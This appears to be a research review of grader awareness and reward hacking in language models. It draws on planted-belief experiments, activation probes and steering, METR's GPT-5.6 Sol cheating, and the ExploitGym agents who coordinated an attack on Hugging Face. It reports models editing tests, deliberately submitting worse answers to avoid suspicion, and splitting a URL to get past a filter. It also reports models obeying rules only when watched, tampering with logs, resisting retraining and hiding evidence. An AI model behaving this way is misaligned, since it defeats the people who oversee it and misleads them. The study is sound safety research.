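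The untreated late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87%, so the documents about a grader that rewards task completion hardly changed its behaviour. Nearly all of the gap comes from the copy that became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The simplest interpretation is that the checkpoint already acted as if graders reward finished work, which was probably true of most of its training. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate substantially. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general, regardless of who the documents said valued it.

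Even the copy that broke its promise only 9% of the time is not a reassuring example of honesty. The leadership in its world wants the task done, so the copy is still siding with the grader against its developer. A developer who saw only the copy's behaviour would probably call it well aligned.

The effect also appeared in Log Falsification, where the gap between the two beliefs was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. This makes it less likely that the result depends on some detail of the promise scenario. For this run of o3, then, there is direct evidence that beliefs about the grader affect what the model does, and that this effect grew during training.

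### Models that had learned to cheat

If the measure detects reward-seeking, it should be high for a model that has learned to cheat its grader. Redwood Research supplied two such models, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5. Both had learned to edit the test files during reinforcement learning on coding tasks scored by unit tests. The method had already needed a lot of adjustment, and these models were a fair test of it because Højmark and colleagues had no part in training them.

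On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference about comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood's researchers had independently got the impression that the gpt-oss model was quicker to start seeking reward and reasoned about it more openly, which fits its larger increase. The documents may also have been less relevant to Kimi because they were full of claims about OpenAI.

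The documents never mention unit tests that a model could edit, so learning a narrow trick such as rewriting a test file would not explain a switch from loops to comprehensions. That favours the view that learning to cheat had made the models more attentive to graders in general. After the document training, however, the gpt-oss cheater edited test files in only 2% of runs, no more than the original model, so the training had evidently changed more than the model's beliefs. It still cheated by other means, and got an impossible test to pass in 39% of runs compared with 16% for the original, mostly by writing code that returned the required answer for that one input.

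The original gpt-oss-120b, which started at 33 points, already sided with the grader on average. OpenAI released it to the public as a finished model, so a lean towards the grader can occur outside partly trained checkpoints too, although matters of code style are very different from broken promises.

### Acting for the grader without mentioning it

Højmark and colleagues also gave two o3 checkpoints tasks designed to tempt a reward-seeking model, and counted how often they wrote about graders and how often they acted to satisfy them. In one run, a model found a hidden grading script in its working folder, saw that it checked for a particular code pattern, and added that pattern to a program that didn't need it.

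The checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Even if every transcript that mentioned the grader also ended in such an action, at least 7% of all transcripts (39 minus 32) would contain the action without mentioning the grader. The true share could be much larger, because a model can write about a grader and then ignore it. However, the judge may have missed some remarks, especially in prose as odd as o3's, and some actions may have matched what the grader would reward by coincidence. Still, a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed a fair number of these cases.

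### How far the results reach

The strongest results come from checkpoints that had no safety training, all from one training run of one model family. Nobody outside OpenAI uses these models, and the 87% figure does not estimate how often the released o3 breaks promises. Most of the tasks are short programming problems, whereas the researchers worry most about long projects with little supervision. The method may be hard to extend to such projects, since the models recalled the planted facts less reliably in complicated settings.

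The documents about one authority could also have been more convincing than those about another, even though the researchers matched them for length, number and tone. They argue that such a difference can't explain a change between checkpoints, because every checkpoint read the same documents. That holds only if the difference affects early and late checkpoints equally. As a model gains experience of graders, it might find it easier to believe that graders check for quotation marks, but no easier to believe that executives care about them. When asked to rate how realistic the documents were, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings than the early one, by a similar amount for every authority. The researchers regard this as weak evidence, because a model's rating of a document may not reflect how much it absorbs from it.

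If a new model showed no gap, the result would be hard to interpret. The team adjusted its recipe many times before it got reliable readings, so the documents might have failed to instill the intended belief, or the model might not seek reward. More capable models may also notice that someone has planted a belief in them. The comparison covers only the four authorities the researchers thought to include. OpenAI's published rules for its models might influence a model more than the grader does, but nobody has added them to the comparison.

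None of these experiments shows why a model tries to please its grader. A commenter on the toy number task argued that only a model interested in the immediate reward would exploit the hint so openly, because a model with longer-term plans would avoid revealing itself over something so trivial. Schoen disagreed, arguing that the checkpoint had never been penalised in training for looking misaligned. It therefore had no reason to expect bad consequences from openness, and it might correctly expect developers to deploy it anyway.

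Planted beliefs could in principle also help show whether a model wants a grader's approval for its own sake or only to protect some other aim. Højmark and colleagues note that a model with only the second motive has no reason to keep pleasing graders once they can't affect that aim. A researcher could write documents describing a grader that still prefers one style but whose verdicts no longer change the model or its deployment. A model that wanted approval for its own sake should keep writing in the grader's style, while one that wanted approval as protection should stop.

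## Evidence from internal activations: awareness that is not written down

An experiment with planted documents shows how a belief about the grader affects a model, but researchers have to judge from the model's behaviour whether it adopted the belief. If they have access to the weights, they can also look for the belief in the model's internal activations. This is most useful when the trace never mentions a grader, as in the runs where o3 checkpoints still acted to satisfy one.

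### How to look for a concept inside a network

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for that token, called an activation. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers, and text that involves such a concept tends to have activations further along its direction.

A probe measures how far along such a direction an activation lies. To find the direction for "this is a test", researchers can write pairs of prompts that differ only in that respect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used 16 pairs, with wording such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and "You are talking to a real user:". If a(x) is the activation at the last token of prompt x, the direction is the average difference within the n pairs,

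v = (1/n) · Σ [ a(test prompt i) − a(ordinary prompt i) ],

and a new prompt gets the score

s(x) = a(x) · v / ‖v‖.

(The paper subtracts the other way round, which only flips the sign.)

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the evaluator prompt gave (1, 5) and the real-user prompt (1, 2). The difference is (0, 3), so the score is the second number. A new prompt with activation (7, 4) would score 4, which is closer to the evaluator's 5 than to the user's 2, so the probe would classify it as a test. But the second number might actually track formal language, in which case the probe would also classify a solicitor's letter as a test.

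Real probes have the same weakness. In all six open models the paper examined, the probe at the best layer distinguished benchmark questions from real chatbot conversations with a score above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Random directions did not, so the result is not a general property of activations. But benchmark questions also differ from chats in topic, tone and layout, and the comparison with random directions can't rule out that the probe detected one of those differences instead.

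The probe's score also barely predicted whether a model would write that it was being tested. On 1,000 honesty questions, the rank correlation between the two was below 0.19 in every model at every layer, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. This may be partly because the data varied so little. All the questions came from one benchmark, and the judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs.

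Steering uses the same direction to intervene. While the model is writing, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to its activations:

a′ = a + α · c,

where c is the direction scaled to the size of a typical activation. A positive α pushes the model towards the concept and a negative one pushes it away. The researchers steered four of the open models. In three of them, a push towards "test" raised the average awareness score, which runs from 0 to 3. The largest rise was about 0.7 points in the smaller Olmo 3 model and about 0.2 in the larger one. A push away did little, since the scores were already near zero.

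Steering with this direction can make the model remark on tests, but that doesn't show that the direction causes such remarks without steering. Strong steering can also break the model. At some settings, Qwen3-32B returned empty responses.

Probes and steering both require the researcher to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, from a great many activations. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them,

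a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where the d's are the features and almost all the f's are zero. People or another model then label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. For example, when Claude Opus 4.8 described an image that nobody had attached, a "missing attachment" feature was active during its reasoning. The labels are guesses, however, and a concept with several parts may not have a feature of its own.

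A natural language autoencoder describes activations in sentences instead of using a dictionary of features. One part writes a short description of an activation, and another is trained to rebuild the activation from that description, so training favours descriptions that preserve information. The descriptions are far easier to read than a list of features, but they can include invented details because a language model writes them.

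Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same network with different safeguards, shows both strengths and weaknesses of these descriptions. In one test, the model had instructions not to access the internet directly, and a filter blocked its first attempt. In its trace, the model proposed checking whether the network was reachable, but its next command split the web address into pieces to get past the filter. The autoencoder described the activations there as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". This description is easy to trust because the command itself confirms it.

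In another test, the model calmly refused to consent to retraining and wrote that it would not sabotage anything. Descriptions of its activations on those words included "weighing sabotage". But a model has to represent sabotage to write that it won't commit it, so the description may identify the concept correctly but misstate the model's attitude toward it. Anthropic warns against reading such descriptions as the model's real stance. By themselves, they show only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it reasons about the concept or acts on it.

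### Unwritten grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an analysis of tens of thousands of episodes (single attempts at a training task) sampled from across the model's reinforcement learning. In each episode, researchers took the activations at 50 random tokens in the model's own text and used a natural language autoencoder to translate them into written descriptions. A Claude-based classifier then judged whether each description concerned a grader or a marking scheme.

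In about 5% of episodes, the model's internal activations showed signs of grader awareness although neither the prompt nor the model's writing had mentioned grading. The signs appeared on ordinary code, unrelated reasoning and text meant for the user. A monitor that read only the traces would have missed all of these episodes.

Anthropic thinks 5% could be an underestimate because the researchers looked at so few tokens. If a model represented its grader at 1% of the tokens in an episode, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them only 39% of the time:

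1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

But sampling many tokens also creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose one flagged description is enough to count an episode, and the autoencoder and classifier between them wrongly flag one description in a thousand. The share of episodes flagged by mistake would then be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or almost the whole reported 5%. These error rates are invented, and errors within an episode are unlikely to be independent, but they show how accurate the classifier has to be before the figure means much. Anthropic says that other early experiments give it some confidence that the autoencoder isn't simply hallucinating the awareness. It doesn't trust the method to give precise rates, and the 5% is an average over training that may not hold for the finished model.

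A second classifier flagged 0.5% of episodes for exploitative awareness, meaning that the model adapted its behaviour to game the grader instead of doing what the task intended. This figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, so it can't be used to calculate what share of the silent cases were exploitative. It may be normal for a model to think about marking criteria after reading them in the prompt.

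Thoughts missing from the plain meaning of a trace might still be hidden in its wording. To check this, Anthropic trained one copy of the base model on about 9,000 of Opus 4.8's reasoning traces from mathematics problems, and another on the same traces after an older Claude model had paraphrased them. The two copies performed almost equally well, even though paraphrasing would have destroyed most codes based on word choice or punctuation. The SPAR team proposed a similar test for nonsense text but did not run it. Anthropic's result suggests that Opus 4.8's mathematical reasoning means what it appears to mean. If the model was also thinking about a grader, that thought was probably absent from the text, though the experiment didn't test for thoughts about graders.

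### Where grader awareness appeared in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic went further with the next model, though it ran the grader analyses on a version that differed from the released one in ways that could change the results. It sorted its coding environments, the sets of programming tasks used in training, by the risk that the model could exploit a grader that was itself a language model. For instance, the model has more room to flatter the grader when its code is judged on good coding habits than when its code is run through unit tests.

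The researchers again translated 50 random activations per episode. A Claude model then judged whether each episode showed unwritten grader awareness and, if so, whether it was nominal (the model merely registers that a grader exists) or exploitative. Most of the awareness was nominal. Both kinds were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and the exploitative kind occurred almost only there.

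This comparison may be biased because the Claude model that made the final decision was given a summary of the training environment. If the summary showed that the grader was easy to exploit, the model could have been more likely to conclude that exploitation had occurred.

Anthropic's probes provide a partial check because they don't involve that judgement. The researchers compared the activation for a plain statement that the assistant is writing code with activations for longer statements, such as one adding that a language model will mark the code's style. They then measured how closely each episode's activations matched the resulting directions. Probe scores were higher overall in the high-risk environments than in the low-risk ones, and within the high-risk environments they were higher for episodes in which the autoencoder had detected grader awareness.

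The comparison within the high-risk environments is more convincing than the comparison between kinds of environment, because different kinds also contain different programming tasks. But the probes and the autoencoder were applied to the same 50 tokens, so both could make the same mistake if passages about tidy code tend to resemble passages about being graded on tidiness.

The researchers could not measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders. They think either the dictionary had no suitable features or their way of interpreting features was inadequate, perhaps because "grader awareness" combines several simpler ideas. Sparse autoencoders had helped somewhat with Opus 4.8, where features for cheating and for evaluation awareness led researchers to transcripts in which the model asked what a grader was looking for. But finding transcripts worth reading is easier than measuring how often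 a model has an unwritten thought. The failure therefore isn't strong evidence that the awareness was absent, though it leaves the measurement without a third source of support.

Grader awareness also grew during training, mainly in the high-risk environments, and the nominal kind grew more than the exploitative kind. A monitor that checked the traces for references to guidelines that didn't exist in the task also found an increase, but it flagged far fewer episodes than the autoencoder did. OpenAI found an increase in o3's written reasoning too, but people reading Fable 5's traces would have seen only a small part of its increase.

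In one of the autoencoder's examples, a coding agent found a finished reference solution in its project's history, which no rule forbade it to consult, and copied a name from it. In its trace, the agent presented this as a sensible naming choice. The autoencoder's description was "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering practice' not just 'matching the grader'". A language model asked to describe an activation from such a passage might well supply this motive itself, because the agent had already recognised in its trace that the task was graded and acknowledged the reference solution.

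Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a later model than Fable 5, reports in its executive summary that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties. This overall verdict could hold whether Opus 5 had more or less grader awareness than Fable 5.

### What happened when researchers suppressed the representation

A model can represent a grader internally without trying to please it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings as evidence of reward-seeking in existing models, but their own definition also requires that a model's beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. The important evidence is therefore how the model's behaviour changes when someone suppresses the representation.

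Anthropic did this with steering. The researchers built three directions from prompts about being graded or about exploiting a language-model judge, then steered the model away from each while it worked on a sample of high-risk coding tasks. As a control, they used a meaningless direction built from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station. They kept the steering weak enough that output quality barely changed.

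They measured three habits of presentation that they suspected graders had encouraged:

- flagging minor decisions as judgement calls;
- drawing attention to its own good conduct;
- announcing that it had followed the user's instructions.

All three became less common, and the model earned less of the reward that depended on such behaviour. Steering with the most specifically targeted direction lowered the reward most. Anthropic also saw that the steering mainly affected how the model presented its work, and hardly changed the overall content of its solutions. It found no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

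This is the best evidence from inside a network that a representation of the grader influences what a model writes. It supports the claim that beliefs about the grader guide behaviour, but only for fairly trivial behaviour, such as writing short statements about good conduct that an engineer reading the code might prefer to do without.

The steering may have done more than change the model's beliefs about who was grading it. One of the three directions came from a prompt about using a style that exploits a judge, so subtracting it could have weakened conspicuous style directly. To separate these effects, it would help to test a direction taken from a prompt that describes conspicuous style without mentioning a judge. If subtracting that direction removed the same habits and lowered the reward just as much, beliefs about a grader would not be needed to explain the result.

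Grader awareness was low when the model did real coding work inside Anthropic, which fits the idea that the representation responds to features of training tasks and isn't always present. To find out which features mattered, the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, with more realistic user messages and parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The presentation habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Something else about the training prompts must therefore also encourage the habits. The model may simply have learned to write this kind of report in response to this kind of prompt.

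Anthropic gives two reasons to worry about grader awareness. Good habits learned for the grader might not carry over to real use, and a model that learns to exploit graders might become readier to exploit success criteria in general. The steering results provide some evidence of the first problem but don't directly address the second. Anthropic suggests testing the second by steering the model towards grader awareness and seeing whether it cheats more, but did not run that experiment. Its ordinary alignment tests should reveal a general tendency to exploit success criteria, unless the model behaves better in them because it recognises them as tests.

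### Steering away from the idea of a test

That possibility is why researchers steer models away from evaluation awareness during alignment tests. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.8 using three directions in the model's activations. One contrasts being tested with having a conversation, another contrasts monitored output with unmonitored output, and the third contrasts agents that behave differently when observed with agents that don't. The researchers pushed the model away from each direction in 200 simulated scenarios. They chose these scenarios partly because the model often wrote about being tested when it was given them.

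Written remarks about evaluation became less common, and misaligned behaviour rose moderately. The largest increases were in helping people with harmful requests, deceiving users unprompted, leaving out important facts, and giving answers that didn't match the reasoning. Power-seeking and other misbehaviour that had been almost absent stayed rare. In the scenarios that changed most, the model often identified a problem while reasoning, then went ahead anyway or didn't mention it.

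Anthropic tentatively accepts the interpretation that Opus 4.8 is a little more honest and thorough when it suspects a test. But steering with meaningless directions also reduced the remarks and increased misbehaviour, though usually by less, and one such direction reduced the remarks about as much as the real ones did. All the steering also made the output measurably worse, especially along the monitoring direction. So when a steered model notices a concern but fails to mention it, the cause may be that it thinks it is unobserved, or just that steering has made it less capable. The most informative result is therefore the difference between the real and meaningless directions, which is smaller than the full effect of the real ones.

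Different methods for measuring evaluation awareness can also give different results for the same transcript. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared probes, autoencoder descriptions and the model's answers to direct questions afterwards. All three showed high rates of awareness in simulated tests, but they were only weakly correlated across transcripts. Anthropic considers two explanations: evaluation awareness has several aspects, or the measurements are noisy or flawed. In either case, a low score from one method is not enough to show that a model is unaware.

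A more basic difficulty with o3 concerns the assumption behind a direction built from "evaluation" and "deployment" prompts, which is that the model organises its thoughts around that distinction. OpenAI gives reasons to doubt this. In the traces quoted earlier, o3 uses "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably, and a model can reason about monitors without first deciding what kind of situation it is in. OpenAI suggests that such reasoning may become increasingly independent of whether the model is actually in training, a test or ordinary use.

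This matters for cases like the sandbagging experiment, where both prompts announced an evaluation but o3 talked about it more only when it had a reason to fail. A probe that distinguishes evaluation from deployment might have given the same score for both prompts. If steering along the probe's direction left o3's behaviour unchanged, this could mean that thoughts about oversight don't affect what o3 does, or that the researcher had steered the wrong thought. A more suitable contrast might be between an action that someone will check and the same action unchecked, in the same setting.

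### Behaviour that depends on oversight without talk of tests

A recent experiment shows that a model can respond to oversight without believing that it is in a test. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Kimi K2.6 a general aim of helping as many people as possible over time and knowledge of how oversight works, but no examples of behaving differently when unobserved. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where a company rule conflicts with helping the user, such as a rule that a sales assistant should recommend an expensive plan to everyone.

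The reward depended on doing the task well and obeying the rule. Every training episode took place under monitoring that the model could discover, so a model that always obeyed and a model that obeyed only when watched would earn the same score. The researchers measured the difference with

oversight gap = share of monitored runs that obey − share of unmonitored runs that obey.

Across three kinds of task, the gap grew from 1–18 percentage points before reinforcement learning to 43–95 afterwards. Tests found almost no evaluation awareness at either stage.

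After training, however, when the model obeyed under monitoring, its trace contained instrumental reasoning about oversight in 92–100% of cases. For example, it reasoned that breaking the rule in front of a reviewer could get it taken out of service, and that future users would then lose its help. This reasoning did not require the model to think it was being tested, because a company might well review a sales assistant's conversations.

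A monitor that searched these traces for "this is a test" would flag nothing. A count of metagaming could also miss the reasoning, because OpenAI's definition excludes oversight that the task itself fully describes. Unlike in Fable 5, where the thought was missing from the text, the reasoning here was written in plain English, but the usual measure is designed to detect a different thought. The type-hint coders described earlier are a clearer example of unwritten awareness, because they kept behaving differently in test-like settings after researchers had filtered every detectable mention of a test from their reasoning.

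The comparison model in the same study shows that the cause of a difference in behaviour can't be inferred from the difference alone. This copy had learned about tools and the consequences of oversight but had not been given the long-term aim. Before reinforcement learning, it obeyed the sales rule in 47% of monitored runs and 12% of unmonitored ones, a gap of 35 points. The copy with the long-term aim had a gap of 10 points on the same task. When the comparison model obeyed under monitoring, its reasoning was mostly about following company policy. The other copy's reasoning was mostly about staying in service to help future users, so measuring only the gap would have identified the wrong model as the greater concern.

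It is uncertain how common such behaviour would be in ordinary training. The researchers chose the wording of the requests partly so that many traces would show the strategic motive and the model would rarely obey in unmonitored runs. The result held fully on one other open model, partly on a second and not at all on Nvidia's Nemotron models. It also did not extend to self-preservation schemes on a separate benchmark.

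### Checking the tools while models still write about graders

A study of this kind could help test tools for reading activations, because the researchers know when the model is being watched and have its written reasons for obeying. If a probe or an autoencoder failed to detect a representation of the reviewer in those runs, researchers would have little reason to trust it on a model that wrote nothing about being watched. OpenAI is following a similar plan with metagaming, using traces in which models still state their thoughts about graders to check other detection methods before the reasoning becomes unreadable or disappears from the text.

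Researchers could then use a tested probe on the released o3 in Log Falsification, where written metagaming nearly disappeared for reasons that are still unexplained. Finding a representation of the grader there wouldn't prove that the model kept honest logs because of the grader. To show that, researchers would have to suppress the representation and see whether the false entries came back.

OpenAI warns that penalising a model whenever a probe detects thoughts about a grader may teach the model to avoid detection while still having those thoughts. Anthropic says it never used probe scores as a direct training signal for Mythos 5, though it sometimes fixed problems in the training tasks that it had found through monitoring. Such fixes exert a weaker form of the same pressure, since they change the training in response to probe results but don't reward the model for having activations that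 the probes don't flag.

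## Traces from real cheating episodes and from everyday use

Researchers designed most of the tests described so far to bring out thoughts about graders, so those tests can't show how often such thoughts matter elsewhere. Agents have also interfered with scoring on tests meant only to measure their ability. These episodes leave a record of what the agent did as well as what it wrote, so readers can compare the two.

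### Checkpoints that looked for their grader

As described earlier, an o3 checkpoint found a hidden grading script and added the code pattern the script checked for. Those actions are almost enough to explain the episode without the reasoning text. Interpreting another transcript depends more on the text, in which the model names evaluators and graders as its highest priority, above the user's instructions. Højmark and colleagues picked both transcripts by hand, so the transcripts show only that such cases exist.

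Checkpoints searched for graders more often as training went on, but OpenAI reports that the rate of successful reward hacking it observed across all training tasks stayed very low over the same part of the run.

### An answer made worse on purpose

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes an episode in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task. It deliberately submitted a less than perfect answer because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Højmark and colleagues recount the case in one sentence and don't report how many traces Anthropic read to find it, so their account doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

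The trace adds more here than in the o3 runs. A reviewer who saw only the model's actions, opening the labels and then submitting an answer with mistakes, might conclude that it hadn't used the labels. The model's remark in the trace rules that out.

It might seem that a model that wanted marks would have submitted the perfect answer. But suppose a score of s leads to an inspection with probability q(s), and an inspection reduces the score to zero. The expected score is then

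s · (1 − q(s)).

In an invented example where an inspection reduces the score to zero, a score of 100 that prompts an inspection 30% of the time averages 70, while a score of 90 that prompts one 5% of the time averages 85.5. So a model that cared only about its score could still do better by making mistakes on purpose. The model could also have wanted to hide the breach for another reason, such as avoiding retraining, and the quoted words fit both motives. It seems to have had in mind a second check besides the scorer, but by "anyone" it might have meant a person, a monitoring program or nobody in particular.

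### GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's tests

METR (2026) reported in June on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw reasoning. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

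Sol cheated so often that METR couldn't get a reliable estimate. In some intermediate submissions, it included code meant to reveal what the hidden tests contained. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

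| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR trusts |

METR says it observed substantial awareness of the situation and reasoning about the evaluation environment, but its post does not say how many traces it read, so we can't tell how often models thought about the tests before cheating. Even without that count, code that retrieves information about hidden tests makes little sense unless the model represents such tests in some way. METR also notes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

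OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR drew some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI avoids training on the reasoning trace and monitors its internal use of models, and METR thought these practices would probably reveal more serious tendencies too. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR already showed signs of this, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence.

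### What the agents in the Hugging Face attack believed

The following month, OpenAI ran a large experiment on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests hacking ability. Each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into in the specified way, so many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

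METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, nearly all from an internal research model and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol.

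Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. Submitting it would have earned them a pass, but they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check whether they had obtained the flag through the specified flaw. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents therefore put a great deal of effort into making an illegitimate success look legitimate and into finding out how the scorer worked. They attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how it worked. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer and were less interested in stealing solutions. This fits with the fact that many were confident their own tasks had no legitimate solution.

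Without the reasoning and the messages, the attack would look like an attempt to steal an answer key, but the text suggests a different motive. The text is also unusually good evidence of what guided the agents, because they were wrong about the scorer. Agents held back a flag that would have passed, which can be explained by the scorer they imagined but not by the one OpenAI used.

This was not a controlled experiment, because there was no comparison group of agents with a different belief. The agents also had some basis for their belief, since under the instructions an agent would fail if it used any other approach, and agents had read the paper describing the benchmark. Part of this reasoning might not count as metagaming under OpenAI's definition, because the rule was in the task.

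### "Poisoned" and "causal"

The agents also developed a vocabulary for their imagined scorer. It is much easier to interpret than o3's, which appears in lines such as "Provide disclaim disclaim watchers", because many agents used the words with one another and acted on them. They called the scorer "causal" because they thought it would trace how an agent had obtained its flag. An agent was "poisoned" if its transcript already contained a flag obtained the wrong way. Consistent with these meanings, agents warned newcomers not to look at the flag, and poisoned agents tried to remove the evidence.

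Individual passages were still hard to read. METR says both the messages and the reasoning made little sense without a lot of context, and it marked parts of its paraphrases as uncertain.

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of what they had done, and looser criteria put the figure at about 50%. Yet they seemed unconcerned that a scorer reading the whole transcript would also see them planning it. One wrote: "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged? Yes transcript." METR suggests that training may have taught them not to worry about this, since OpenAI tries not to train on reasoning, though they could also have picked up the assumption from the benchmark's paper. In the cases METR saw, when agents gave a reason for tampering, it was always to fool the automatic scorer, never a person.

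Some of the tampering worked, leaving false records of what an agent ran or what came back in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case METR found was a small and obvious test. In one of these, the recorded command and result don't match, and the agent wrote in its reasoning that its test had succeeded. Researchers usually check what a model writes against the record of what it did, but in this case the reasoning was more reliable than the record.

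### Why agents helped one another

The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but METR says they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were inclined to help their peers. A wish for a high score therefore doesn't fully explain the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board quickly joined in. The LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, includes the paraphrased reasoning of one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious.

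Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, which seems to conflict with reward-seeking. The agents recruiting for these experiments looked for others that had little of their budget left, and told some that they were already poisoned and had nothing to lose. Helping therefore put little of the recruits' reward at risk, but that doesn't explain why they helped. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have helped partly out of a habit of doing what other agents ask. METR did not investigate this.

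### Who did the reading

Many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three investigators could not read them all. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in computing credits, and inspected a small number of the passages it found. Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, it described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the agent had acted deceptively.

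Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. METR didn't notice Sol lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed. OpenAI limited the published report to thirty verbatim extracts of reasoning, and the investigators paraphrased others. The agents' beliefs about the scorer are the best-supported part of the account, because they appear in the agents' messages, reasoning and actions. METR's impressions of how deceptive or well coordinated the agents were depend more on Sol's judgement.

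### Rates in everyday traffic

Written reasoning of this kind is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI sampled its staff's recent Codex conversations and ChatGPT traffic from the public. After an initial flagging step, human reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of the Codex conversations and about 0.03% of the ChatGPT turns. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness that the model was in real use.

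The two figures don't show that ChatGPT metagames three times as often. They come from different models, and one counts whole conversations while the other counts single replies. If a ChatGPT conversation had ten replies, each with an independent 0.03% chance of containing such reasoning, the share of conversations affected would be

1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰ ≈ 0.3%,

which is about 30 times the Codex figure. Real replies within a conversation aren't independent, so the true ratio could be quite different.

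Both rates are probably too low, because a person could confirm only what the first step had flagged. In OpenAI's later study of GPT-6 Astra, the rate of written awareness of being tested was 0.76% in the original Codex conversations. That is 76 times as high, but the models and the counting method had changed. All these rates are far below the more than 50% that o3 reached in some alignment tests.

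Metagaming was also rare in some of the tests. Schoen's examples for the late o3 checkpoint are very simple Python exercises, one-off questions about AI research, and tasks in which the user explicitly permits something that would otherwise look alarming. Bug-fixing is just as ordinary, but the checkpoint wrote a great deal about graders when doing it. Schoen's informal rule is to imagine a model that has seen only difficult tasks scored on their results, and to ask when thinking about the scoring would have helped it. On an easy exercise, the obvious solution passes, so the model has little reason to guess what the tests check. If he is right, the difficulty of a task may matter more than whether it comes from a test or a real user.

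### Reflexes and the pursuit of reward

The attack on Hugging Face surprised nostalgebraist because he uses GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every day and can't recall seeing it cheat. He argues that a model that cheated whenever it could would be almost useless, because it would waste time looking for answer keys that don't exist. Much of his work with Sol is discussing software design, where it is hard to say what would count as cheating. But he also gives it programming tasks, and it is so reluctant to change existing tests that he often has to push it to delete outdated ones. He does see smaller faults, such as Sol not mentioning flaws in its work that it probably knows about.

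He explains the difference with his distinction between reflexes, which stay the same whatever the model learns about its situation, and the pursuit of reward, which adapts. The hackers were pursuing reward, because when one approach failed they worked out why and tried another. Claude Fable 5's stock phrases are reflexes, because it can accurately explain why a phrase annoys a particular user and then use it again. He thinks that nearly all the bad effects of training that show up in daily use are reflexes, and that flexible pursuit of reward appears mainly in situations that look like graded exercises.

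He supports this with an informal comparison. When he has a model improve something in a loop and reports a score after each attempt, it focuses too much on the score and finds solutions that miss the point. The results are much better when he gives it the same marking criteria as a description of what he wants.

Schoen replied that nostalgebraist was giving too much weight to his own experience. Other people, including Greenblatt, report misbehaviour in their daily work, and Schoen believes most users would agree that models reward hack fairly regularly in ordinary coding. He added that nobody had claimed models do it all the time, so there was no need to explain why they don't. He also cited the experiments with planted documents as evidence that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. He thought OpenAI had probably trained Sol's skill at software design with model graders and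 written marking criteria, in which case design work is closer to graded training than nostalgebraist supposed.

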